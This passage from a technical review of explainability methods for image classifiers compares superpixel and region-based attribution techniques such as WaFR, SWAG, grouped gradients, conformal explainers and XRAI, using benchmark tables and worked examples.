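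Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that reveal the class, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the page around it. However, they selected the 15 documents by the text-box result and don't say how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. Still, anyone who had used only SLIC would probably have overlooked the problem in most of these documents.

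### Pictures with billions of pixels

The cost of removal grows with the picture if the regions stay small. An image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels contains more than a million squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and larger squares may hide a small piece of evidence. Danese and colleagues designed WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine) for this problem:

1. Divide the image into 16 squares and measure how much the class's logit changes when each one is replaced.
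2. Split every square whose effect exceeds 25% of the largest effect at that level into four, and test the new squares.
3. Continue until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide.
4. Rank the rest of the image with a linear model fitted to 127 random combinations, as in LIME but with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero.

If only one square per level needs splitting, the search takes 1 + 16 + 4 × 8 = 49 runs for the 8,192-pixel image, and the linear model brings the total to 176. In a synthetic test with one small target per image, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel lay on the target at least 99.5% of the time at every image size. For methods that enlarged their regions along with the image, the rate was at most 7% at the largest size.

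The main test used microscope slides of lymph nodes, each with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. The classifier cuts a slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, encodes each patch and combines the results into a tumour score. The table gives results for 45 slides with tumours. All methods reused the same stored patch encodings. AUROC measures how well the map separates tumour patches from nearby normal ones, where 0.5 is chance. The pointing game counts how often the top-ranked patch is at least half tumour. h-Shap calculates Shapley values for quarters of the image, then splits the important quarters into quarters and repeats the calculation.

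| Method | Classifier runs | Time | AUROC | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | 50 | 0.05 s | 0.624 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 1.83 s | 0.815 | 0.19 |
| Partition Explainer | 500 | 1.97 s | 0.736 | 0.02 |
| h-Shap (31 slides) | 24,151 | 21.9 s | 0.917 | 0.02 |
| WaFR | 178 | 1.06 s | 0.949 | 0.89 |

The times exclude the initial encoding, which took about 37 seconds per slide. Without stored encodings, the median time on five other slides was 16 minutes for WaFR, 1.1 hours for LIME and 19 hours for h-Shap. ShapBPT could not run because its tree would have needed about 1.8 terabytes of memory. WaFR also had the best deletion score among the removal methods, so its advantage went beyond agreement with the pathologists' outlines. Grad-CAM did better than WaFR on localisation and deletion, but it needs access to the network's internals.

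The search depends on the score changing noticeably when a single region is removed. Danese and colleagues built a classifier that needed only one of several identical targets, and WaFR found one of two targets in one image and one of four in another. On trained networks and images with two or four copies of the target, WaFR, h-Shap, RISE and single-region removal each found 29% to 70% of the copies.

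## Averaging gradients within superpixels

LIME and similar methods need hundreds or thousands of classifier runs to score the superpixels of one picture, while a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. Several methods combine superpixels with gradients by computing an attribution for every pixel and then giving each superpixel the sum or average of its pixels' values. This takes little more computation than a gradient map and smooths out the speckle, but the smoother map is not necessarily more faithful.

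### A fast substitute for LIME

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, divided each image into superpixels with Quickshift, LIME's default method. They scored each superpixel by summing the absolute values of its pixels' attributions, and tried nine kinds of pixel attribution.

To test the rankings, they removed superpixels, highest-ranked first, until the network misclassified the picture, then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked. The table gives the average share of superpixels removed for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation pictures. The last column shows how often the top superpixel matched LIME's with 1,000 samples.

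| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Same top superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 34.5% | 34.5% | |
| Gradient | 14.2% | 61.5% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2% | 65.8% | 41% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 11.4% | 66.6% | 45% |
| LIME, 50 samples | 13.1% | 60.8% | 44% |
| LIME, 75 samples | 11.2% | 64.0% | 51% |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 6.9% | 76.2% | |

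Guided Backpropagation did about as well as LIME with 50 to 75 samples, but clearly worse than LIME with 1,000. The time saved matters most for video. Guided Backpropagation took 0.13 seconds to score the segments of a 16-frame clip, compared with 1.0 seconds for LIME with 50 samples and 1.5 seconds with 75. These times exclude segmentation, which both methods need.

Summing the attributions within each superpixel favours large superpixels. If all pixels had the same attribution, a superpixel of 2,000 pixels would rank above one of 500. Ranking large superpixels first improves the score on the removal test, because the test counts superpixels rather than pixels, and removing a large superpixel destroys more of the picture. That may be why Hartley and colleagues found that the sum of absolute values worked better than the alternatives they tried.

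### SWAG

Two years later, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues replaced the sum with an average in *SWAG* (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients). The method takes the Guided Backpropagation map, keeps the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels, and averages these values within each of about 300 SLIC segments. On VGG-16, one map took 0.12 seconds, compared with 5.80 for LIME and 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

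SWAG can also use the gradients to draw the segments. One version adds a third term to SLIC's distance between a pixel and a cluster centre:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$, $d_s$ and $d_g$ are the differences in colour, position and guided gradient. A larger $w$ makes its term count for less. Another version drops the colour term, so the segments depend only on position and gradient. The table shows deletion scores on ImageNet; lower scores are better.

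| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the picture's centre | 0.153 | 0.177 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| SWAG, ordinary SLIC segments | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, segments from colours and gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 |
| SWAG, segments from gradients alone | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided Backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |

The best map in the table uses no superpixels. Averaging changes a map least when the pixels in a segment already have similar values, and segments drawn from the gradients have this property by design. Part of these segments' advantage may therefore come from preserving more of the pixel map. But they also improved LIME's deletion score on VGG-16, from 0.107 with ordinary SLIC segments to 0.082. This is better evidence for the segments, since LIME doesn't use gradients to score them.

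SWAG depends heavily on Guided Backpropagation. Replacing it with plain gradients raised the deletion score on ResNet-50 from 0.119 to 0.190 (lower is better). An edge detector that didn't use the network scored 0.188 and random noise scored 0.210, so averaging plain gradients over superpixels did no better here than averaging edge strength. Guided Backpropagation did much better than either, but its maps change little with the chosen class, and averaging cannot add class information that the pixel map lacks.

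Hartley and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked pixels in the training and test pictures and retrained the network, which reversed part of the ranking of the methods. On a dataset of bird species, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.173 for SWAG, 0.210 for LIME and 0.231 for single-pixel Guided Backpropagation. On dog breeds, the pixel map scored 0.435, worse than a map of closeness to the centre (0.393). They think the pixel map is too precise to find all the informative regions. Another possible reason is that a retrained network can learn to fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a missing block, which would give region maps an advantage in this test.

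SWAG's best localisation results were also close to those of a trivial map that scores each pixel by its closeness to the image centre. With one way of turning maps into boxes, SWAG's error on VGG-16 was 45.0%, compared with 47.7% for the trivial map and 51.8% for Grad-CAM.

### Maps from networks trained on the same data

Two networks trained on identical data can give different gradient maps of the same picture. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNette. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Their validation accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%.

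For each picture, Woerl and colleagues averaged the 30 gradient maps to get a mean map $\mu$, and computed the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 30 values at each pixel. They then compared the overall sizes of the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59 on ImageNette, so the variation between networks was about 1.7 times as large as the pattern they shared. The averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across the datasets. VGG-19 and ResNet-101 had lower ratios than ResNet-18 on ImageNette, which suggests that depth makes the problem worse.

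The maps differ by more than speckle. Woerl and colleagues picked two networks to show the variation, and the maps from these networks for a photograph of a golf ball highlighted very different areas from the mean map. In a separate comparison, starting the networks from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choices during training also contribute. The variation also affected LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, though it affected Grad-CAM less at the last layer.

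Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps from tens of separately trained networks. The random part of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ networks, so 30 networks would raise a ratio of 0.59 to about 3.2. This requires training all the other networks, and the average map hides behavior specific to any single classifier.

### Replacing each gradient with its group mean

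Gong and colleagues try to reduce the same variation without training more networks. Their method replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its superpixel. For a pixel $i$ in superpixel $S_k$, which contains $|S_k|$ pixels, the new value is

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{j \in S_k} \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_j}$$

The average gradient over a superpixel $S_k$ is also the derivative of the class probability $P_c$ with respect to $t$ when every pixel in the superpixel changes by $t/|S_k|$. It therefore measures how $P_c$ changes when the whole region gets slightly brighter by the same amount.

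Their definition of stability concerns two networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose training sets differ in at most one example. An attribution method $I$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every picture $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert I(f_1, x) - I(f_2, x) \big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the expectation is an average over the possible training sets and the randomness of training. Gong and colleagues prove that grouping never makes this bound worse. The proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Suppose the two networks' gradients differ by $e_1, \dots, e_n$ at the pixels of one superpixel. The squared distance between the pixel maps is then $\sum e_i^2$, and between the grouped maps it is $n\bar{e}^2$, which cannot be larger. The same holds for the whole picture, because both networks receive the same picture and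 therefore have the same superpixels.

They also calculate that grouping reduces the squared error by exactly the group size times the variance of the errors in the group. Each error is the difference between the trained network's gradient and that of an ideal network trained on unlimited data. If the errors in a group of four pixels are 3, 1, −1 and 1, the squared error is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The average error is 1, so grouping leaves four errors of 1 and a squared error of 4. The variance of the original errors is 2, so the reduction of 8 equals 4 × 2.

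For CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on separate parts of the data and divided each image into about 100 SLIC segments. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made EfficientNet-B0 networks from different software packages and segmented the images with Quickshift. Grouping clearly raised the structural similarity between the two networks' maps. It also gave more stable maps than LIME, Score-CAM and XRAI.

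Gong and colleagues compared superpixels with the same number of square patches and the same number of random pixel groups. The table below gives deletion and insertion scores, in per cent, on 200 ImageNet pictures.

| Map and score | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: deletion (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Gradient: insertion (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
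| Integrated Gradients: deletion | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Integrated Gradients: insertion | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| SmoothGrad: deletion | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| SmoothGrad: insertion | 60.3 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 44.8 |

For plain gradients, superpixels improved the insertion score considerably but hardly changed the deletion score. For Integrated Gradients, insertion improved and deletion got worse. A third score, the correlation between a region's average attribution and the effect of masking it, changed by at most about one percentage point. These results are better than Gong and colleagues expected, since they didn't design the method to improve faithfulness and thought it would lose some.

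Squares also beat single pixels on insertion, by 3.8 points for plain gradients, although their borders ignore the picture's content. Some of the 8.7-point gain from superpixels may therefore come from restoring the picture in connected pieces, which a classifier can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. But superpixels do much better than squares on deletion. Quickshift may produce smaller segments where a picture has more detail, which would preserve more of the gradient map there.

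Gong and colleagues found that 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels gave a good compromise between stability and faithfulness, while much larger superpixels could harm both. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of these superpixels contains 25 to 50 pixels and is about five to seven pixels wide. Most superpixels in LIME explanations are much larger and often cover a whole ear or wheel. The experiments therefore support light smoothing that follows edges in the image more than object-sized segments.

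### What the stability results leave open

The following objections are not from Gong and colleagues' paper. They follow from its definitions and some simple arithmetic.

The proof doesn't use the pixels' colours or positions, so it works for any grouping. It covers random groups, which did much worse than superpixels in the table above, and even a single group for the whole picture, which would give a blank map. Any reason to prefer superpixels must therefore come from the experiments rather than the theorem.

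The error calculation also leaves out the detail lost in averaging, because it averages the ideal network's map too. Suppose the ideal gradients of the four pixels are 4, 0, 0 and 0. With the errors from the earlier example, the trained network's gradients are 7, 1, −1 and 1, which average 2.

| | Values at the four pixels | Squared distance from the ideal map | Squared distance from the grouped ideal map |
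|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal map | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | |
| Grouped ideal map | 1, 1, 1, 1 | | 0 |
| Trained network, single pixels | 7, 1, −1, 1 | 12 | |
| Trained network, grouped | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 4 |

Grouping reduces the squared error from 12 to 4 by the paper's measure. Measured against the original ideal map, it increases the error to 16, because the network relies on one pixel and averaging spreads that pixel's importance over all four. Grouping helps by this stricter measure only if the errors vary more within a group than the ideal gradients do. This is more likely in small groups, which fits the advice to use many small groups.

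Structural similarity can also overstate the agreement between grouped maps. It compares two images in small sliding windows by their average values, how much the values vary, and whether they vary together. When two maps share the same superpixel borders, both are flat in any window inside a superpixel, so they agree completely on variation there regardless of how the two networks work. The effect is strongest for large superpixels, since small ones leave few windows without a border. Comparing the similarity scores of superpixel maps with those of maps grouped into equally large squares would show how much of the gain in similarity comes from this effect.

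The theory also covers how well a map generalises, meaning how much its distance from the ideal map differs between training pictures and new ones. The paper proves that this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for an $\varepsilon$-stable method. Grouping lowers this limit, but the paper's conclusion that it also reduces the difference itself doesn't follow, because the difference for single pixels might already be well below its limit and smaller than the difference for grouped maps.

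The benefit of averaging also depends on whether the errors of neighbouring pixels are independent. If they are, averaging 36 pixels makes the random part of the map about six times smaller. But the golf-ball maps suggest that attributions from different networks can differ over whole areas of a picture, and averaging within small patches cannot remove such differences.

Finally, a signed average can erase real evidence. Suppose a classifier detects stripes with the score $S = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$. The striped pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) gets a score of 2, and uniform grey, with all pixels at 0.5, gets 0. The pattern determines the whole score, but the gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so their average is zero. This is correct for a uniform brightening, which leaves the score unchanged, but misleading as a measure of the region's importance. SWAG avoids the cancellation by taking absolute values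 first, at the cost of keeping noise:

| Gradients within a superpixel | Signed average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 1, 36 pixels | typically about 0.17 in size | about 0.80 |

Averaging signed gradients within a superpixel suppresses both stripes of alternating sign and random noise, while averaging absolute values keeps both, so neither method can separate the two. For Integrated Gradients, signed averaging preserves completeness because each superpixel's total stays the same. But it violates the dummy axiom, because a pixel that doesn't affect the network's output gets a share of its neighbours' attribution.

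### Localisation with Neuro-Activated Superpixels

Boubekki and colleagues cluster a network's activations to make segments called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), and averaging over these segments can improve localisation a lot. They averaged existing maps over either SLIC or NAS segments and drew a box around the bright area. They then counted how many bird photographs had a box whose intersection over union with the human-drawn one was at least 30%, 50% or 70%. The combined score is the average of the three. The table shows results for ResNet-18, with changes in percentage points.

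| Map | Combined | 30% overlap | 50% overlap | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 9.9 |
| Change with SLIC | −1.1 | −1.0 | −3.4 | +1.1 |
| Change with NAS | +8.9 | −3.0 | +8.6 | +21.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 63.6 | 95.4 | 71.3 | 24.0 |
| Change with SLIC | −8.1 | −1.5 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| Change with NAS | +0.8 | −3.8 | −2.7 | +9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.7 | 68.8 | 31.4 | 9.9 |
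| Change with SLIC | +1.5 | +5.0 | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Change with NAS | +1.5 | −1.1 | +3.3 | +2.4 |

Grad-CAM++ gained the most, probably because its coarse grid usually locates the bird but rarely matches its outline. NAS provides a sharper outline if the network's activations separate the bird from the background. The gain therefore shows that the segments fit the birds, but not that the attributions became more faithful. In the same study, SLIC and NAS segments scored similarly on a removal test, even though their localisation differed.

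The benefit also depends on the network. Boubekki and colleagues describe the improvement at 70% overlap as consistent for all methods and networks, but in their VGG-16 results, NAS lowered relevance propagation's score by 8.2 points at 70% overlap and its combined score by 9.5 points. SLIC lowered the combined score by 11.0 points. The original relevance map had done unusually well on VGG-16, with 44.9% of boxes passing the 70% test, so there was more detail for averaging to remove.

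### How much of the picture is enough

Instead of colouring every region by its average, an explanation can show only the regions that are enough for the classifier to give the same answer. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* chooses these regions with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from earlier examples. For a confidence level of 95%, the method has three steps:

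1. For each picture in a calibration set, find the highest attribution threshold at which the classifier still predicts the same class when it receives only the pixels above the threshold.
2. Choose a common threshold that at least 95% of these individual thresholds reach or exceed.
3. For a new picture, keep everything above the common threshold and set the rest to the baseline.

The superpixel version keeps a whole SLIC segment if enough of its pixels (100 in the example code) are above the threshold. The table compares it with the pixel version at 95% confidence. "Size" is the average share of the image kept, and "same class" is how often the predicted class stayed the same. FastSHAP is a network trained to estimate Shapley values in a single pass.

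| Dataset and attribution method | Pixels: size | Pixels: same class | Superpixels: size | Superpixels: same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, gradient | 67% | 87% | 59% | 96% |
| ImageNette, FastSHAP | 37% | 85% | 37% | 96% |
| Dogs and cats, FastSHAP | 19% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Flowers, gradient | 98% | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The superpixel version came closer to the target than the pixel version in all four cases. On dogs and cats, the pixel version kept a much smaller region but missed the target by six points, so the smaller size is not a clear advantage. The regions can also be too large to explain much. For the gradient map on flowers, the superpixel version kept 82% of the picture and still fell short of 95%.

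These shortfalls can occur despite the paper's guarantee because the proof doesn't address the effect of extra pixels or superpixels. The common threshold is usually lower than the picture's own threshold, so the explanation contains more than it needs. The guarantee covers only whether the explanation includes a smaller set that was enough on its own, and the extra parts can still change the prediction. For example, the ears and muzzle alone might be enough for "husky", but adding some snow might change the answer to "wolf". Superpixels probably reduce such changes because they leave the classifier with more natural-looking pieces, but they don't rule the changes out.

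### Averages over named segments

The methods above explain one picture at a time. To compare averages across many pictures, a user needs segments that correspond from one picture to the next. Boubekki and colleagues obtained such segments by forming clusters from all the bird pictures together. On correctly classified pictures, relevance propagation gave the cluster with heads, tails and eyes an average attribution of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the other clusters. Integrated Gradients gave nearly equal averages of 0.45 and 0.44, respectively.

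*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses named segments, such as "eyes" or "watermark", from a text-prompted segmentation model. Its Segment Attribution Table lists each segment of an image with its average attribution. The method takes the absolute value only after averaging, so that opposite signs cancel and segments with consistent evidence rank higher. Stripes whose gradients alternate in sign would rank low here too.

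There are two ways to combine the tables from many pictures. Relative aggregation averages a segment's value over only the pictures that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all the pictures and counts the value as zero where the segment is absent. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 pictures and has an average attribution of 0.0135 in those 20. Its relative value is then 0.0135 and its absolute value is 0.0027. A mane that appears in every picture with a value of 0.0051 would rank below the watermark in the relative table and above it in the absolute table. Someone looking for a rare shortcut needs the relative table, along with the number of pictures used to compute each average.

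In one test, Hinns and Martens trained classifiers on horses and zebras after adding watermarks to random corners of zebra pictures. In their example aggregate table, the watermark had an average attribution of 0.0135, ahead of the mane at 0.0051 and the hooves at 0.0013. They report that the tables revealed the watermark even when it appeared in a small share of the pictures and barely affected accuracy. Averaging attributions by name helps here because the watermark's position varies, so averaging the heatmaps by position would spread its attribution over four corners.

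A second test used BAR, a dataset of actions whose training pictures pair each action with a typical setting, such as climbing with rock walls. Hinns and Martens trained one network on these pictures and another on a more varied mixture. For all three actions they show, the second network's maps gave more attribution to the person and generally less to segments such as rock or water. The person still ranked first in only one of the six tables. Because the two networks differ in a known way, their tables are easier to interpret than a single network's would be.

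The results for ordinary ImageNet classes are harder to judge. For 100 pictures of chihuahuas, VGG-16 appeared to rely most on the eyes and other parts of the face. But the main analysis used deep Taylor decomposition, whose positive relevance rules can lose information about the chosen class. Six attribution methods produced largely the same ranking, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. Absolute aggregation ranks a segment last in every picture where the segmentation model fails to find it, so easily detected segments tend to rank high for all methods.

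A table covers only the regions that were named in advance. For the ImageNet classes, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions of each class, edited the lists and gave them to the segmentation model. If a classifier relied on a background object that was not on the list, the table would have no row for it.

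## XRAI, which ranks overlapping segments by attribution

A map averaged over superpixels depends on a single segmentation, so a badly placed border affects the scores on both sides. XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces this dependence by segmenting the image several times and choosing among the overlapping segments. The name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", according to *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (2025).

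### How XRAI builds its ranking

1. Segment the picture six times with Felzenszwalb's graph method, setting its scale parameter to 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, from fine to coarse.
2. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels on every side.
3. Compute Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, which gives each pixel $i$ an attribution $A_i$.
4. Start with an empty mask $M$. For each remaining segment $s$, calculate the mean attribution of the part that the mask doesn't yet cover:

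$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

5. Add the segment with the highest $g_s$ to the mask. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the mask covers the whole picture or no segments remain.

XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they join the mask. Kapishnikov and colleagues widen the segments because the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. This greatly enlarges small segments. For example, a segment of 4 by 5 pixels grows to about 200 pixels, ten times its original area.

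Suppose a picture has six pixels with attributions 5, 1, 2, 0, 1 and −3, and the segmentations produce the segments {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The table shows the gain of each segment in each round, with the winner in bold.

| Segment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | **3** | | | |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2.67 | **2** | | |
| {3, 4, 5} | 1 | 1 | **0.5** | |
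| {6} | −3 | −3 | −3 | **−3** |

XRAI ranks pixels 1 and 2 first, then pixel 3, then pixels 4 and 5, and finally pixel 6. In round 2, only pixel 3 of the segment {1, 2, 3} is still uncovered, so the gain is that pixel's attribution, which is 2. The overlap lets XRAI separate pixel 3 from pixels 4 and 5, although no segment contains pixel 3 alone.

According to a footnote in the paper, the published results use a different gain, the mean attribution of the whole mask after the segment is added. This gives the same order for the six pixels, but it can favour small segments with weak attributions. If the mask has 100 pixels with a mean of 3, adding 100 pixels with a mean of 2 lowers the mask's mean to 2.5, while adding 10 pixels with a mean of 1 lowers it only to 2.82, so the second segment would be added first despite its weaker attributions. According to the same footnote, computing the gain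 on only the uncovered part can produce better results.

### Why sums over regions can be more reliable

Completeness guarantees that the attributions from Integrated Gradients have the right total, even when the split between individual pixels is unreliable, as in the two-pixel test. With two baselines, this total is the model's output for the image minus the average of its outputs for the baselines. Summing over a region also removes some noise. In a balloon photograph shown by Kapishnikov and colleagues, some areas have high attributions at single pixels that nearly cancel over the region, so XRAI ranks these areas low.

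The main example in the XRAI paper is a photograph of a cat and a dog, with "cat" as the class to explain. The gradient map marks both animals, because changing the dog also changes the softmax probability of "cat". Integrated Gradients gives both animals a mix of positive and negative values, but their sum is positive inside the cat's box and negative inside the dog's, so XRAI ranks the cat higher. The dog's sum might not be negative if the map explained the cat logit instead of the probability.

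Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the signs by adding the animals to an empty picture one at a time. The cat raises the output from near 0 to 1, and the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so they assign the dog −0.4. But Integrated Gradients fades in both animals together, and completeness fixes only the total for the whole picture. The function $F = c\,(1 - 0.4d)$, where $c$ and $d$ are the visible strengths of the cat and the dog, reproduces their numbers. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions are

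$$\int_0^1 (1 - 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.8 \quad \text{for the cat}, \qquad \int_0^1 (-0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = -0.2 \quad \text{for the dog.}$$

They add up to the correct total of 0.6, but the dog's −0.2 differs from both the effect of adding the dog first (0) and the effect of adding it after the cat (−0.4). The sign is right in this example but may not be in others. If each pixel in the two-pixel test stood for a large region that brightened evenly, one of two equally important regions could still get a sum of zero.

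XRAI does not check for such errors. After step 3 it uses only the attribution map and never runs the classifier on an image with a region added or removed. This takes much less computation than LIME or a region search, but errors in the sums can make the ranking wrong.

### The Information Curves

In the same paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed two scores that resemble the insertion test. Both start from a completely blurred picture and sharpen it in the order that the map gives. For each partly sharpened picture, they record how much information it contains and how well the classifier performs on it:

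- The **Softmax Information Curve** plots the probability of the original label for the partly sharpened picture, divided by its probability for the original picture.
- The **Accuracy Information Curve** plots the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly, after grouping the partly sharpened pictures by how much information they contain.

The score is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The horizontal axis is the file size of the partly sharpened picture divided by that of the original, with both saved as lossless WebP files. File size approximates entropy, a measure of information that is infeasible to compute exactly for a photograph.

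An ordinary insertion test would count restored pixels instead. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this puts maps with connected regions at a disadvantage, because a few scattered pixels along edges can reveal more than the same number in a flat area. A sketch of a cat, for example, is easier to recognise than a patch of its fur. Edges also take more bytes to store, so restoring them adds more to the file size. If two maps each restore 20% of the pixels and bring the probability back to 80% of its original value, but the first map's image compresses to 30% of the original file size and the second's to 50%, the first map gets the better curve.

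The correction may go too far. Scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background are hard to compress regardless of how they affect the classifier's output, so the score may favor connected regions simply because they are connected. Kapishnikov and colleagues also argue that people find cluttered maps harder to understand, but that supports preferring regions only for plausibility, not faithfulness.

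### XRAI, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

The table shows the areas under both curves on ImageNet validation pictures.

| Method | ResNet50, softmax | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
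| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM are best described as tied on the paper's softmax and accuracy scores, although XRAI "outperforms all other methods" according to a figure caption. XRAI leads on both scores with Inception, but Grad-CAM has the higher softmax score on ResNet50, 0.760 against 0.749. XRAI's lead in accuracy is only 0.001 on ResNet50 and 0.003 on Inception, and the table gives no margins of error.

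XRAI's advantage over Integrated Gradients is much larger, but how much of that comes from better attributions is hard to tell. Kapishnikov and colleagues did not try ranking regions with an edge map or a random map, which would have shown how much using connected regions helps on its own.

XRAI matched human outlines of objects in ImageNet pictures clearly better than Grad-CAM did. In the next table, AUC measures how well a map separates the object from its background. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the map and the outlined area, so lower is better.

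| Method | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the methods rank similarly against object outlines and on the Information Curves, and suggest using the curves when no outlines are available. But XRAI leads Grad-CAM by 0.094 in AUC against the outlines and barely leads it on the curves. XRAI's segments follow edges in the image, which helps it match the outlines even if the classification doesn't depend on those edges.

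In the example maps, when a picture contains two birds or snails, Grad-CAM tends to mark an area between them, while XRAI can mark each one separately. For a Sussex spaniel, Grad-CAM starts at one eye and grows outwards, whereas XRAI picks out both eyes and the snout.

### Later comparisons

In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI again with both ordinary Integrated Gradients and their guided version, which follows a path chosen to avoid noise. The table gives the softmax scores, using black and white baselines for the methods that need them.

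| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with guided paths | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Ordinary XRAI scored below Grad-CAM on all three ImageNet networks but far above it on Open Images, whose photographs often contain several objects, which may favour XRAI. Most of the improvement on Inception came from changing from single pixels to XRAI regions, which raised the score from 0.499 to 0.736. Guided paths added only 0.016.

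The baseline still matters after grouping. On ImageNet with Inception, XRAI's localisation AUC was 0.765 with a black baseline, 0.820 with black and white, and 0.843 with two random baselines. On retina photographs, grouping lowered the localisation AUC of Integrated Gradients from 0.833 to 0.793 with a black baseline. XRAI drops small segments and widens the rest, so it is probably a poor fit for the tiny spots in these photographs.

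XRAI has done well in other medical tests. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods on chest X-rays. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map marks most of the abnormal area and little else. Their baseline was the average of all the human-drawn areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

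| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average human-drawn area | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only one of the eight methods that significantly beat the average area on either task. It still did much worse than networks trained for localisation, which Arun and colleagues recommend for finding the abnormality. They also warn that the drawn areas can miss what the classifier uses. For example, a chest tube suggests a collapsed lung, but much of the tube may lie outside the drawn area.

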